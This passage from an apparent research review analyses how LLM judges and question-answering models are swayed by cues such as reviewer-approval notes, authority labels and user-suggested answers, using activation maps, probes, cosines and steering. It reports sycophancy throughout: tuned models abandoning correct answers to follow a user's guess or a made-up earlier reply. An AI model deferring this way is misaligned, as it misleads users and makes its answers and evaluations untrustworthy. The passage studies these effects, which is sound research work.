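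Xu and colleagues suggest that judge models start near a default score and lower it for bad signs more readily than they raise it for good ones. GPT-4.1 barely reacted to positive cues even under the strict prompt, where its clean average was 5.27, so scores already near the top of the scale can't explain the asymmetry.

Another possibility is that the presence of a note itself lowers the judge's score. Both reviewers' notes lower Llama's score, including the one that reports high approval. Suppose the note's presence has one effect, and its percentage raises or lowers the score by an equal amount. The presence then lowers the score by 1.01 points, and the percentage shifts it by 0.55 either way. For refinement, the note's presence raises the score by 0.10, and its content shifts it by 0.67 either way. On this reading, bandwagon bias comes mostly from the note's presence, while refinement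 bias comes mostly from its content. The assumption of equal strength is arbitrary. A neutral note would measure the effect of presence directly, but Xu and colleagues' cues don't include one.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, most of which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. The models compared pairs of answers, with a note that gave one of the two assistants an identity, such as "refugee". In the median model, these notes changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. A neutral note, which described the assistant as a software engineer, changed about 4. The identities themselves therefore seem to have had no effect.

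Xu and colleagues' negative diversity cue attributes the answer to "a known extremist", which discredits the source without identifying its demographic group. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels giving an author's gender had a negligible effect on LLM judges, with no systematic pattern. The drop of 0.94 points is therefore poor evidence of prejudice against social groups.

The penalties also vary by subject. The penalty for the extremist label is 2.03 points on BBQ and 1.86 on SocialMaze, but between 0.55 and 0.77 on the other benchmarks. The penalty for missing citations is 1.25 points on medical questions and 0.32 on SocialMaze. Xu and colleagues write that bandwagon bias peaks on reasoning benchmarks. The penalties on CommonsenseQA (2.46) and ARC-Challenge (2.13) fit that claim, but the penalty on GSM8K, which tests mathematical reasoning, is only 1.21, less than the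 1.45 on MMLU's knowledge questions. These differences suggest that Llama doesn't apply one fixed penalty to every cue, though a single mechanism that responds to context could also produce them.

Newer judges may have different weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues tested five ordinary LLM judges from 2026 and counted a bias only if a cue clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Bandwagon cues didn't meet this standard in any of the five, but emotional tone, which barely moves Llama's scores, did sway them. Fine-tuning can apparently make a model susceptible to majority opinion. Bandwagon cues changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, and 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it. Because these tests used pairs of answers, the different ranking of bias types may reflect the task as well as the models' age.

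### Is marking down an unpopular answer a bias?

A majority opinion can be good evidence. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that if each voter is even slightly more likely to choose the right answer than any other answer, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

Suppose each reviewer independently approves of a good answer with probability 0.6 and of a bad one with probability 0.4. Each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 1.5, and each disapproval divides them by 1.5. If two out of ten reviewers approve, even odds fall to 1.5⁻⁶ ≈ 0.09, a probability of about 8%, so a judge that ignored these reviewers would discard useful information.

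Xu and colleagues' notes are weaker evidence, because they give a percentage without saying how many reviewers there were or who they were. But it's unclear that the notes exert the kind of pressure people usually mean by a bandwagon effect. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of triggers for cognitive bias in news, doesn't count polling data as a trigger unless the text uses it to create social pressure or to make disagreement look unreasonable.

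The position of the note also matters. When an answer ends by claiming that 96% of reviewers liked it, it looks like self-promotion, which may be why Llama marks it down. A strict grader could reasonably do the same.

Xu and colleagues answer this objection with human ratings of bandwagon, authority, diversity and refinement cues. For each type, three graduate students compared 250 answers with and without the cue. Average ratings for overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99, where 3 meant equal quality, and a statistical test placed every average within 0.30 of 3. Since people didn't lower their ratings, Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge models overreact to the cues rather than sensibly weighing evidence.

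That conclusion doesn't follow, because the students saw both versions and the judge sees only one. Anyone who compares two identical answers can see that they are equally good, whatever a note says about one of them. A fairer test would ask different people to score single answers, some with the note and some without, and they might well give lower scores to the answers described as unpopular. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) cites Asch's conformity experiments, in which people revised correct judgements under social pressure. It also mentions the later distinction between informational influence, in which people treat others' opinions as evidence, and normative influence, in which they want to fit in. Only informational influence could justify giving an answer a lower score.

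Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models tend to reject answers with fake references. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the fake reference was in the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was in the better one. They leave open whether this is bias or sound judgement, because some of the references were implausible. A direction extracted from such examples could therefore partly represent reasonable doubt about an answer rather than bias.

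### How to read a two-dimensional map

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance between activations i and j. The method looks for points yᵢ on a plane whose distances match these as closely as possible, for example by minimising

Σ (dᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²

over all pairs. The axes of the map have no meaning of their own, so one can rotate it freely.

A flat map usually has to distort some distances. For example, it can't preserve the distances between four points in space that are all 1 unit apart. The best-fitting square has sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, so two of the six equal distances look about 40% longer than the others. A flat map of thousands of activations with 4,096 entries each must distort distances much more.

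Because the method tries to match all distances at once, the map mostly shows whatever varies most. Two groups can therefore overlap on the map and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose the shifts for two bias types differ by 3 units along one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and both groups have a standard deviation of 5 along two other axes that depend on the question. The map would mostly show the two question axes and mix the groups, although a classifier that used the first axis would be right 93% of the time. If a later layer widened the gap to 15 units, the first axis would vary the most and the groups would separate on the map, even though they were already distinguishable in the earlier layer.

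### Clean and biased activations

Xu and colleagues' first map shows activations at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a relative depth of 0.78. It includes clean answers, answers with negative bandwagon or diversity cues, and answers with positive refinement or sentiment cues. The clean answers form a tight cluster, and most answers with cues lie far from it, whether the cue is positive or negative. Xu and colleagues also coloured the map by score and by source benchmark, and found no pattern with either. They conclude that the separation reflects bias rather than score or subject.

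The colouring makes it unlikely that subject explains the separation. But Xu and colleagues define bias as a change in the score, and a point's position on the map has no visible relation to its score, which weakens their reading. The map may mainly show which prompts contain a cue. The positive refinement cue raises scores and the bandwagon cue lowers them, yet both kinds of answer lie far from the clean cluster.

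The paper also contradicts itself on whether a second method, principal component analysis, confirms this picture. This method keeps the axes along which activations vary most. Xu and colleagues write in the main text that it "yields the same picture", and in an appendix they describe such a map, with clean answers in a tight cluster and biased ones outside it. But in the next paragraph of the main text, they report that clean, positive and negative activations are intermingled along the main components, which cover more than 80% of the variance. They infer from this that the bias shift lies off the dominant axes.

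The two descriptions can't both be true of the same data, because a gap wide enough to separate the groups on the map would be a major source of variation. The two analyses may use different examples. The appendix refers to "effective" samples, those whose scores moved by at least 2 points, while the main text seems to pool all the cued answers. If so, the groups may separate clearly only among the answers that the researchers selected for a large change in score.

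### Maps of two bias types

Maps of the shifts (the cued activation minus the clean one) give more direct evidence on whether bias types are separate. Xu and colleagues map two pairs of types at layers 5, 15 and 25 of Llama: positive refinement with negative diversity, and negative bandwagon with negative diversity. In both pairs, the shifts largely overlap at layer 5 and occupy distinct regions by layer 25. The first pair follows the same progression in Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

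Seven bias types in two polarities make 91 possible pairs, but the maps show only two, and both include the extremist label. Refinement and diversity are also easy to separate, because one cue raises the score and the other lowers it. Even a judge with a single axis from distrust to trust would place them at opposite ends.

Comparing bandwagon and diversity bias is fairer, because both cues are short notes at the end of the answer and both lower the score. But the notes contain different words, and traces of those words alone could separate the shifts on a map.

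The two groups probably also come from different mixes of questions. They include only answers whose score fell by at least 2 points, and the cues have their largest effects on different benchmarks. SocialMaze and BBQ account for 46% of the total penalty from the diversity cue, but only 24% of the penalty from the bandwagon cue. Subtracting the clean activation removes much of the information about a question's subject, but not the way a cue's effect varies with the subject. Xu and colleagues describe colouring only the first map by benchmark, so the maps of shifts could partly reflect the different mixes of questions.

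Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues claim that bias types with benchmark-specific effects also "separate most cleanly" along their own directions in the late layers. They cite an appendix that compares steering with changes to the text and lists cosine similarities between estimators, but it does not measure how cleanly any type separates, so the claim lacks support.

Layer 25 isn't equally late in the three judges. Its relative depth is 0.78 in Llama, 0.63 in Qwen3-14B (40 layers) and 0.52 in Gemma-3-12B (48 layers). In Gemma, then, the two types have already separated near the middle of the network. This supports the claim that the maps change with depth, but not that the late layers are special.

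### Does the signal sharpen with depth?

Xu and colleagues support their maps with four measurements at six layers of Llama. They pool all the negative cues and compare the biased answers with clean ones.

| Measure | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of biased answers far from clean ones | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
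| Linear discriminant separability | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Classifier AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Cosine between discriminant and classifier | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Three of the measures rise steadily, so Xu and colleagues say that the bias signal sharpens with depth. The AUROC, however, peaks at layers 10 to 15 and ends slightly below its value at layer 5. They attribute this to traces of the cue's wording, which the classifier can use in the middle layers and which give way to a cleaner bias axis later.

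This is plausible, since the late layers have to turn the activation into a score and may discard wording that no longer matters. But it also means that a classifier can detect a cue very well from its wording alone, so the separation on the maps is weaker evidence of bias.

The share of "far" answers also needs some caution. By definition, about 10% of clean answers would count as far. The Mahalanobis distance requires inverting a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows, but Xu and colleagues' training split has only about 2,025 clean answers, too few for the matrix to have an inverse unless the researchers adjust it. Even clean activations tend to look further from the average if they weren't used in the estimate. This could inflate the share at every layer, but probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 0.32 to 0.87.

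The table does not compare bias types with one another, so a judge that responded to every cue in the same way could produce the same numbers.

### Dimensions and other models

For every bias type, five components cover roughly the same share of the variance in the shifts (84% to 89%). Xu and colleagues suggest that this similarity reflects how the judge represents bias in general. But they give no figures for a harmless edit, such as a neutral note, so the similarity may not be specific to bias.

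They also calculate the components separately for each type, so bandwagon and diversity shifts could vary along the same five axes or completely different ones. One could check by measuring the share of the variance in the diversity shifts that lies along the five main bandwagon axes. If the axes were the same, that share would be 84% or more. Five random axes in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture about 0.1% on average.

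In their last geometric analysis, Xu and colleagues compare the directions for the same bias type in different judges. An activation has 4,096 entries in Llama, 5,120 in Qwen3-14B and 3,840 in Gemma-3-12B, so they can't directly compute the cosine between directions from two models. They first use random projections to map all three sets of activations into 1,024 dimensions. They then rotate the sets so that the activations for 500 shared questions line up, and apply the same projections and rotations to the bias directions at layer 25.

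| Bias type | Llama and Qwen | Llama and Gemma | Qwen and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement (positive) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Bandwagon (negative) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Authority (negative) | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The cosine between random directions in 1,024 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so these values are far above chance. Xu and colleagues describe the result as partial transfer between models, in contrast to the cosines of at least 0.91 between independent estimators within one model. But the 0.91 figure holds only for estimators of the same family. Estimators from different families have cosines of 0.55 to 0.65 on Llama, so changing the method can alter a bias direction about as much as changing the model.

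Because layer 25 has a different relative depth in each judge, the comparison may underestimate how much the models share. It may also overestimate how much they share about a specific bias. If all these directions partly represent "this answer comes with a warning", Llama's bandwagon direction might be just as similar to Qwen's authority direction. The paper doesn't compare different bias types across judges, and it reports no cosine between two bias types within a single judge. The maps suggest that at least two bias types are distinguishable in Llama, but they don't establish whether any two are geometrically distinct.

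## Evidence from cosines and cross-testing in question-answering models

Gupta and colleagues report the cosines between the directions for different bias types within one model, which the maps of judge activations do not include. They also test whether the direction for one bias type predicts when the model shows another type of bias. The results differ sharply between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, four bias types have similar directions, while in Llama-3.1-8B most of the same directions are close to perpendicular.

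### Seven cues in five models

The study covers the instruction-tuned versions of five open models from different families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo-2-7B. Nearly all the questions come from MMLU, TruthfulQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene).

The researchers prompt the model to answer with a single letter and no explanation, and take the most probable of the letters A to P as its answer. In a pilot where models wrote out their reasoning first, Gupta and colleagues found directions that seemed much weaker and largely unrelated to those from single-letter answers, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

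*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the seven cue types to test GPT-3.5-Turbo. The last two columns of the table give the share of usable questions on which the tuned Llama and Qwen models switched to the cue's letter, calculated from Gupta and colleagues' counts. A question is usable if the model answers it correctly without the cue and, with the cue, either keeps that answer or switches to the cue's letter.

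| Cue type | What the prompt contains | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user writes "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" | 34% | 13% |
| Post hoc | A made-up earlier reply in which the model chose C | 73% | 28% |
| Distractor fact | The first letter of option B and its place in the alphabet | 15% | 14% |
| Distractor argument | Reasoning that supports a wrong option | 56% | 67% |
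| Wrong few-shot | Worked examples with wrong answers | 53% | 12% |
| Spurious squares | Worked examples with a black square beside the right option, then a question with the square beside a wrong one | 60% | 27% |
| Spurious hindsight | Worked examples of bets that turned out as the odds suggested, then a bet that didn't | 55% | 36% |

The squares cue is probably a black square, since Gupta and colleagues use Chua and colleagues' benchmark, where it is one. Gupta and colleagues instead describe the cue as examples whose questions end with the word "squares".

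Several of the original prompts include a reason to discount the cue, such as a warning that the fact may be irrelevant, a statement that the user doesn't know whether the argument is correct, or an instruction to ignore wrong labels in the examples. A model that follows the cue anyway is clearly making a mistake. This was less clear for the reviewers' notes in the judge experiments. Following the user's suggestion is also harder to call a mistake, because a user's guess can be real evidence.

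### Testing a direction on a new dataset

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Gupta and colleagues use each direction as a probe on the one dataset that they left out when building it. The average AUROCs are:

| Bias type | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Post hoc | 0.86 | 0.83 | – | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Distractor fact | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
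| Distractor argument | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Wrong few-shot | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Spurious squares | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

In all 116 tests, the bias direction beat the average for random directions. The hindsight cue can't be tested this way because it has only one dataset. OLMo follows the made-up earlier reply so often that there are too few examples where it resists.

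A direction that worked only for one benchmark's subject matter would fail this test, but one that reflected a preference for certain answer letters could still pass, so the researchers also balanced the letters. Between 11 and 18 of the tests had enough examples for this, depending on the model. After balancing, the mean AUROC fell by 0.03 on Mistral and rose by 0.04 on Gemma. It changed less in the other three models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

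When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test one layer at a time, the signal peaked at a relative depth between 0.55 and 0.74 in all five tuned models. Llama's peak, at layer 17, is at the lower end of this range, and Qwen's, at layer 20 of 28, is at the upper end. Most of the range lies before the last third of the network. A classifier's AUROC also peaked before the late layers in Xu and colleagues' Llama judge, though other measures kept rising. Bias therefore doesn't seem to be easiest to predict in the late layers, though it may be most visible on a map there.

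Gupta and colleagues calculate the cosines on the vector that joins all the layers, so layers with a large gap between the two averages count for more, whether or not they predict the model's answers well. Suppose the shifts for two bias types each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 at one layer, but length 3 and a cosine of 0 at a later one. The cosine of the joined vectors is 0.9 / (1 + 9) = 0.09, so the two biases would look almost unrelated even if the first layer was the one that predicted the answers well. Cosines at the peak layer alone would be more informative.

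### Cosines within and between bias types

Six bias types with four datasets each, plus the hindsight cue, give 25 directions per model. Gupta and colleagues compare all of them on Llama and Qwen:

| Mean cosine | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same bias type, different datasets | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Different bias types | 0.07 | 0.34 |

In both models, two directions for the same bias type are much closer to each other than directions for different types are. This comparison is more convincing than a map of two bias types, because most of the cue's wording should cancel out of these directions.

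The directions could still share a component for "this answer is wrong". On Llama, the average cosine of 0.07 suggests that any such component is small. On Qwen, a shared component could account for some of the overlap.

The cosines within a bias type also show how noisy the directions are. On Llama, directions from different datasets have a mean cosine of 0.77 for post hoc, but only 0.23 for wrong few-shot and 0.22 for spurious squares. Even if these last two biases had the same true direction, we would expect a cosine of only about 0.2 between estimates from single datasets. After averaging over datasets, which removes some of the noise, the cosine between the two types is −0.002, so noise alone doesn't explain their separation.

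### The cluster on Qwen

On Qwen, four bias types have similar directions: suggested answer, distractor fact, wrong few-shot and spurious squares. After averaging over datasets, the six cosines between them range from 0.72 to 0.85. On Llama, five of the same six cosines lie between −0.10 and 0.10. The sixth, between distractor fact and suggested answer, is 0.56, so those two directions are fairly similar even on Llama.

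The next table gives the mean cosines between directions from single datasets. "Inside" means pairs of different bias types, both in the group of four, and "outside" means all other pairs of different types. The rank compares the group with every other possible set of four bias types. There are fewer possible sets for Gemma and OLMo because their hindsight data can't provide a direction.

| Model | Inside | Outside | Rank of the group |
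|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.63 | 0.17 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.24 | 3 of 15 |
| Mistral | 0.20 | 0.13 | 6 of 35 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.07 | 19 of 35 |
| OLMo | 0.25 | 0.29 | 8 of 15 |

For Qwen, a standard significance test gives a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸, which is the probability of such a large difference if the group were like any other. Gupta and colleagues call this figure descriptive because they found the cluster in the same cosines they then tested. Any table of random numbers contains some group of four with a higher average than the rest, so a test that isn't adjusted for the search will exaggerate how surprising that group is.

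The p-value is also far too small because the test treats 264 cosines as independent, when they come from only 25 directions and seven bias types. If we instead count how many of the 35 possible choices of four types would do as well, the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 35. Even that overstates the evidence, because 20 of the 35 choices include the hindsight cue, whose direction on Qwen comes from just 8 followed cues and 14 resisted ones.

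The researchers chose the group using Qwen, so the other models provide a fairer test. The researchers describe the overlap on Gemma and Mistral as weak but significant, with p-values of about 0.001 and 0.02. By rank, however, a random group of four would overlap at least as much 20% of the time on Gemma and 17% on Mistral, so there is little evidence for this cluster outside Qwen.

In Qwen itself, the cluster is close to a single direction. The mean cosine within this group is about 0.74 between directions for the same bias type and 0.63 between directions for different types. However, a quarter of the cosines between types compare directions from the same dataset, while none of those within a type do. Shared questions could make different biases look more alike, as shared speakers did in the speech-processing study described earlier.

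An experiment by Chua and colleagues gives some support for the cluster. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to reason consistently whether or not the prompt suggested an answer, then measured how much of each of the other biases remained. The three biases that cluster with suggested answer on Qwen fell the most. Wrong few-shot fell to 29% of its original strength, spurious squares to 41% and distractor fact to 42%. Hindsight fell only to 73%, post hoc to 74% and distractor argument to 89%.

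If the order were random, these three would have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first out of six. Training on ordinary prompts also weakened some of the biases, but the three still come first after allowing for that. The experiment used a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and written reasoning, so it is only weak evidence that the grouping isn't specific to Qwen.

### Using one bias type's direction to predict another

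In cross-testing, Gupta and colleagues take the direction for one bias type and measure how well it predicts when another type sways the model's answer. Within the group of four, the average AUROC on Qwen is 0.79, and every combination scores between 0.74 and 0.85. Each type's own direction averages about 0.82, so using another type's direction lowers the average only slightly. On Llama, the average falls from 0.71 with the type's own direction to 0.55 with another's, and only 2 of the 12 combinations are clearly above chance.

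Gupta and colleagues present cross-testing as independent confirmation of the Qwen cluster, but although it is a different measurement, it uses the same directions and activations. Two directions with a cosine of 0.85 will usually rank examples similarly, so good cross-testing results are mostly what we would expect from the cosines.

The researchers also test whether one general direction would be enough. They build a direction from all the other bias types, using questions that are not in the test, and compare it with the tested type's own direction. The type's own direction does better in every case on both models, though the general one works better on Qwen than on Llama. Even on Qwen, some of the signal seems specific to the bias type.

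Llama's biases may still have something in common, despite the weak results. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that directions for authoritative wording, credible sources, cited evidence and consensus each steer the model's response to the other cues, in both a Qwen and a Llama model. Those cues all concern whether to trust a statement, so they're more alike than a user's guess and a black square. In Gupta and colleagues' own experiments, cross-bias steering also works better on Llama than the cross-testing suggests.

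### Similar behaviour, different directions

In four of the five models, the cosine between the post hoc and suggested answer directions is no higher than the average for any two bias types, even though the two look like the same kind of bias. In both, the model adopts an answer that is already in the prompt. The cosine is −0.25 on Llama, 0.12 on Mistral, 0.33 on OLMo, 0.34 on Qwen and 0.40 on Gemma.

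The negative value for Llama is unlikely to be noise, because each of these two bias types has consistent directions across datasets in that model. The value for OLMo is less reliable because its post hoc direction comes from a single dataset with only 26 resisted examples.

One possible explanation is that the two biases involve opposite responses to the user. Chua and colleagues' post hoc prompt includes an instruction not to be swayed by the model's earlier answer. If Gupta and colleagues kept that instruction, a model ignores the user when it follows the post hoc cue but defers to the user when it follows a suggested answer. A direction for "defer to the user" would then contribute to the two biases with opposite signs. This is speculation, but it is one way that two similar-looking errors could depend on different information.

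Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, provide behavioural evidence that how a model treats an answer depends on who gave it. They let models answer a question and then had the user reply "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option. The tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B switched their answers on every question they had been most certain about. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the final version of the same model kept to a made-up earlier answer presented as its own about 99% of the time. The model apparently keeps to whatever it seems to have said until the user disagrees.

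### Base and tuned models

Gupta and colleagues also ask where the directions come from. A base model has learned only to predict text. Alignment tuning turns it into an assistant, typically through supervised fine-tuning on example replies, followed by training on preferences between replies. The researchers gave each base model the same prompts as its tuned version and counted how often it switched to the cue's letter. The last two columns give those switches as a share of usable questions.

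| Model | Switches, base | Switches, tuned | Base as a share of tuned | Switch rate, base | Switch rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11 | 5,953 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma | 62 | 5,222 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral | 95 | 5,626 | 1.7% | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo | 280 | 7,146 | 3.9% | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen | 5,580 | 3,677 | 152% | 54% | 24% |

Four of the five base models rarely switch their answers. The raw counts exaggerate the difference between base and tuned models, because base models have far fewer usable questions. Mistral's base model makes 1.7% as many switches as its tuned version, but its switch rate per usable question is 13% as high.

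Qwen's base model is the exception, following the made-up earlier reply 95% of the time, compared with 28% after tuning. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may already have learned to respond like an assistant, though they couldn't test this. Comparing the directions for different biases in the base model would show whether Qwen's cluster also predates tuning.

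Yao and colleagues reach a different conclusion about base models. They tested four of the same five families with one-line claims such as "I think the answer is B", and every base model moved towards the named option. In this setting, tuned models generally switched less often than their base versions. Much of the effect in base models came from the mention of a letter alone. A remark that B was one of the options influenced them about as much as a claim from a stranger described as nearly always wrong, and a professor's claim influenced them somewhat more.

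The format of the prompts may explain the conflict. Yao and colleagues end each prompt with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token even for a base model. Their Llama base model answers 64% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 67% for the tuned version. In Gupta and colleagues' suggested-answer test on MMLU, the base model has only 159 usable questions, compared with 971 for the tuned one. A base model with nearly the same accuracy should have a similar number, so it probably isn't answering normally in Gupta and colleagues' format.

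In the worst case, a base model might output the same letter whatever the prompt. It would get about a quarter of four-option questions right and would never switch answers, so it would seem perfectly resistant to every cue. Counting the letters each base model chose would show whether this happened.

### Why switch rates are hard to compare

Even in a suitable format, a switch rate combines two properties of a model. Yao and colleagues define the lead as the model's preference for its own answer over the suggested one:

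lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is the amount by which the cue reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A base model with a lead of 1 switches after a push of 1.5, but a tuned model with a lead of 5 keeps its answer after a push of 4. The tuned model has the lower switch rate, although the cue influences it far more.

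In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) apply the same idea to 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They find that tuning mainly increases the lead. Small models can become less robust after tuning, while large ones usually become more robust, so Gupta and colleagues' results for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may not hold at other sizes.

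Larger leads should make tuned models switch less, so they can't explain why Gupta and colleagues' tuned models switch so much more than the base models. Either tuning greatly increases the effect of these particular cues, or the base models' low switching rates come from the format.

### Borrowed labels

A base model could represent a bias internally without acting on it. But most of the base models follow the cue too rarely to provide two groups of examples, so Gupta and colleagues group the prompts by whether the tuned model followed or resisted the cue. They run these prompts through the base model, build a direction from its activations, and test it on a held-out dataset as before. A high AUROC would mean that the base model already distinguishes the prompts on which the tuned model will follow the cue.

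Difficult questions alone could produce such a signal, so the researchers repeat the procedure with the cue removed from every prompt and subtract the resulting AUROC from the original. The difference is what the cue adds. The table gives averages for the four families other than Qwen.

| | Tuned model, with cue | Base model, with cue | Base model, without cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
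| Five other bias types | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Only the suggested answer produces a clear signal in the base models. The base models' directions have an average cosine of only 0.04 to 0.10 with the tuned models' directions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold and turns it towards a new direction. But they measure the base signal against prompts without cues and the tuned signal against random directions, so the multiple isn't a like-for-like comparison.

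The method also can't show that base models are insensitive to cues. Both groups of prompts contain the cue, so a response to it that was equally strong in every prompt would cancel out. The probe detects only whether the base model's activations predict which questions the tuned model will follow the cue on.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lineages (the successive versions of one model during training) through 741 saved checkpoints. In each test, they wrote the model's first verdict on a short moral story and then had the user disagree. In most lineages, models already gave way before post-training (the tuning stages after pretraining). But the base model's responses to disagreement barely predicted which stories would sway the finished model. On a scale from 0 (no better than predicting from the model's answers without pressure)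 to 1 (a perfect match), the median base model scored 0.03.

We should therefore expect low AUROCs like those Gupta and colleagues found even from a base model that gives in often, as long as it does so on different questions from the tuned model. Their directions separate questions on which the tuned model gives in from those on which it doesn't, and tuning seems to affect which questions those are. This is a narrower claim than saying that tuning creates the susceptibility.

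### When the change happens

Gupta and colleagues examined four released versions of OLMo-2-7B to find out which stage of tuning matters most. The base model switches to the cue's letter on 5.3% of known questions, compared with 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The directions from the fine-tuned model predict switches almost as well as those from the final model (a mean AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.759), and their average cosine with the final directions is 0.83. The later stages, which include preference training, change comparatively little.

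*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three models and three sycophancy benchmarks to test the common explanation that preference training causes sycophancy because people tend to like replies that agree with them. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. This agrees with the OLMo-2 result, but the base models already scored between 41% and 78%. On the benchmark where the user disputes a correct answer, fine-tuning lowered the score in all three models.

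The timing differs in other model families. Huang and Cai measured how much more often a model drops its verdict after the user disagrees than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 before post-training, soon after the developers added data containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, it rose mainly during supervised fine-tuning, from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded to disagreement from its first available checkpoint.

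The later stages don't have a consistent effect either. Yao and colleagues found that when a user simply asks "Are you sure?" and expresses doubt, OLMo-2-7B gives up correct answers more often after each stage of tuning. In Tülu-3-8B, however, preference training makes this less common. Even within the OLMo-2 family, the 32-billion-parameter model acquired most of its pattern of vulnerable questions in a final stage of reinforcement learning, according to Huang and Cai. The results for OLMo-2-7B therefore show that supervised fine-tuning can establish bias directions, but not that it usually does.

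## Evidence from interventions

Unlike maps, cosines and probes, steering can test whether a direction affects the verdict. It can also test whether two biases are functionally distinct, because a researcher can steer with one bias's direction and check whether the other bias changes.

### Adding and subtracting a direction

Xu and colleagues add the direction v, multiplied by a strength α, at a single layer. Gupta and colleagues steer at every layer at once, using each layer's part of their joined vector.

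Xu and colleagues add a bias direction to a clean answer to test whether it can lower the score without a cue, which they call "attack". They also subtract the direction from a cued answer to test whether the score recovers, which they call "defense". They treat success at both as their core causal evidence.

The two tests are not fully independent, because a vector that lowers scores when added will usually raise them when subtracted. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) added a vector against sycophancy to Qwen3-14B and shifted its preference between two answers by 4.23 on average. Subtracting the same vector shifted it by −3.90. A direction that represented "poor answer" could therefore pass both of Xu and colleagues' tests, even if it had nothing to do with reviewers' notes.

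### Measuring a shift in scores

Xu and colleagues measure the effect with the Wasserstein distance, W₁, which is the smallest average number of points that scores must move to turn one distribution into another. For two sets of equal size, we can sort both, pair the scores in order and average the sizes of the gaps. If the clean scores are 5, 6, 6 and 7 and the steered ones are 3, 4, 5 and 6, the gaps are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so W₁ is 1.5. When all the gaps have the same sign, as here, W₁ equals the size of the change in the average score.

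W₁ has no sign, so it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. It also doesn't depend on which answer received which score. If a judge gives one answer 4 and another 8, and steering swaps the two scores, W₁ is 0. Xu and colleagues therefore also report Spearman's rank correlation between the scores before and after steering, which is 1 if the order of the answers stays the same.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

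For each bias type, Xu and colleagues say they steer at the layer where biased and clean activations are easiest to separate. This is a reasonable starting point, but good separation doesn't guarantee that steering will have a strong effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how well steering worked.

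Xu and colleagues then look for the steering strength, α, that shifts scores the most within two limits. At least 93% of outputs must still be valid scores, and steering must preserve the ranking of answers at least as well as a comparable change to the text does. The search doubles α until it breaks a limit, then narrows the range to find the boundary. The chosen strengths range from 2.19 to 75.75.

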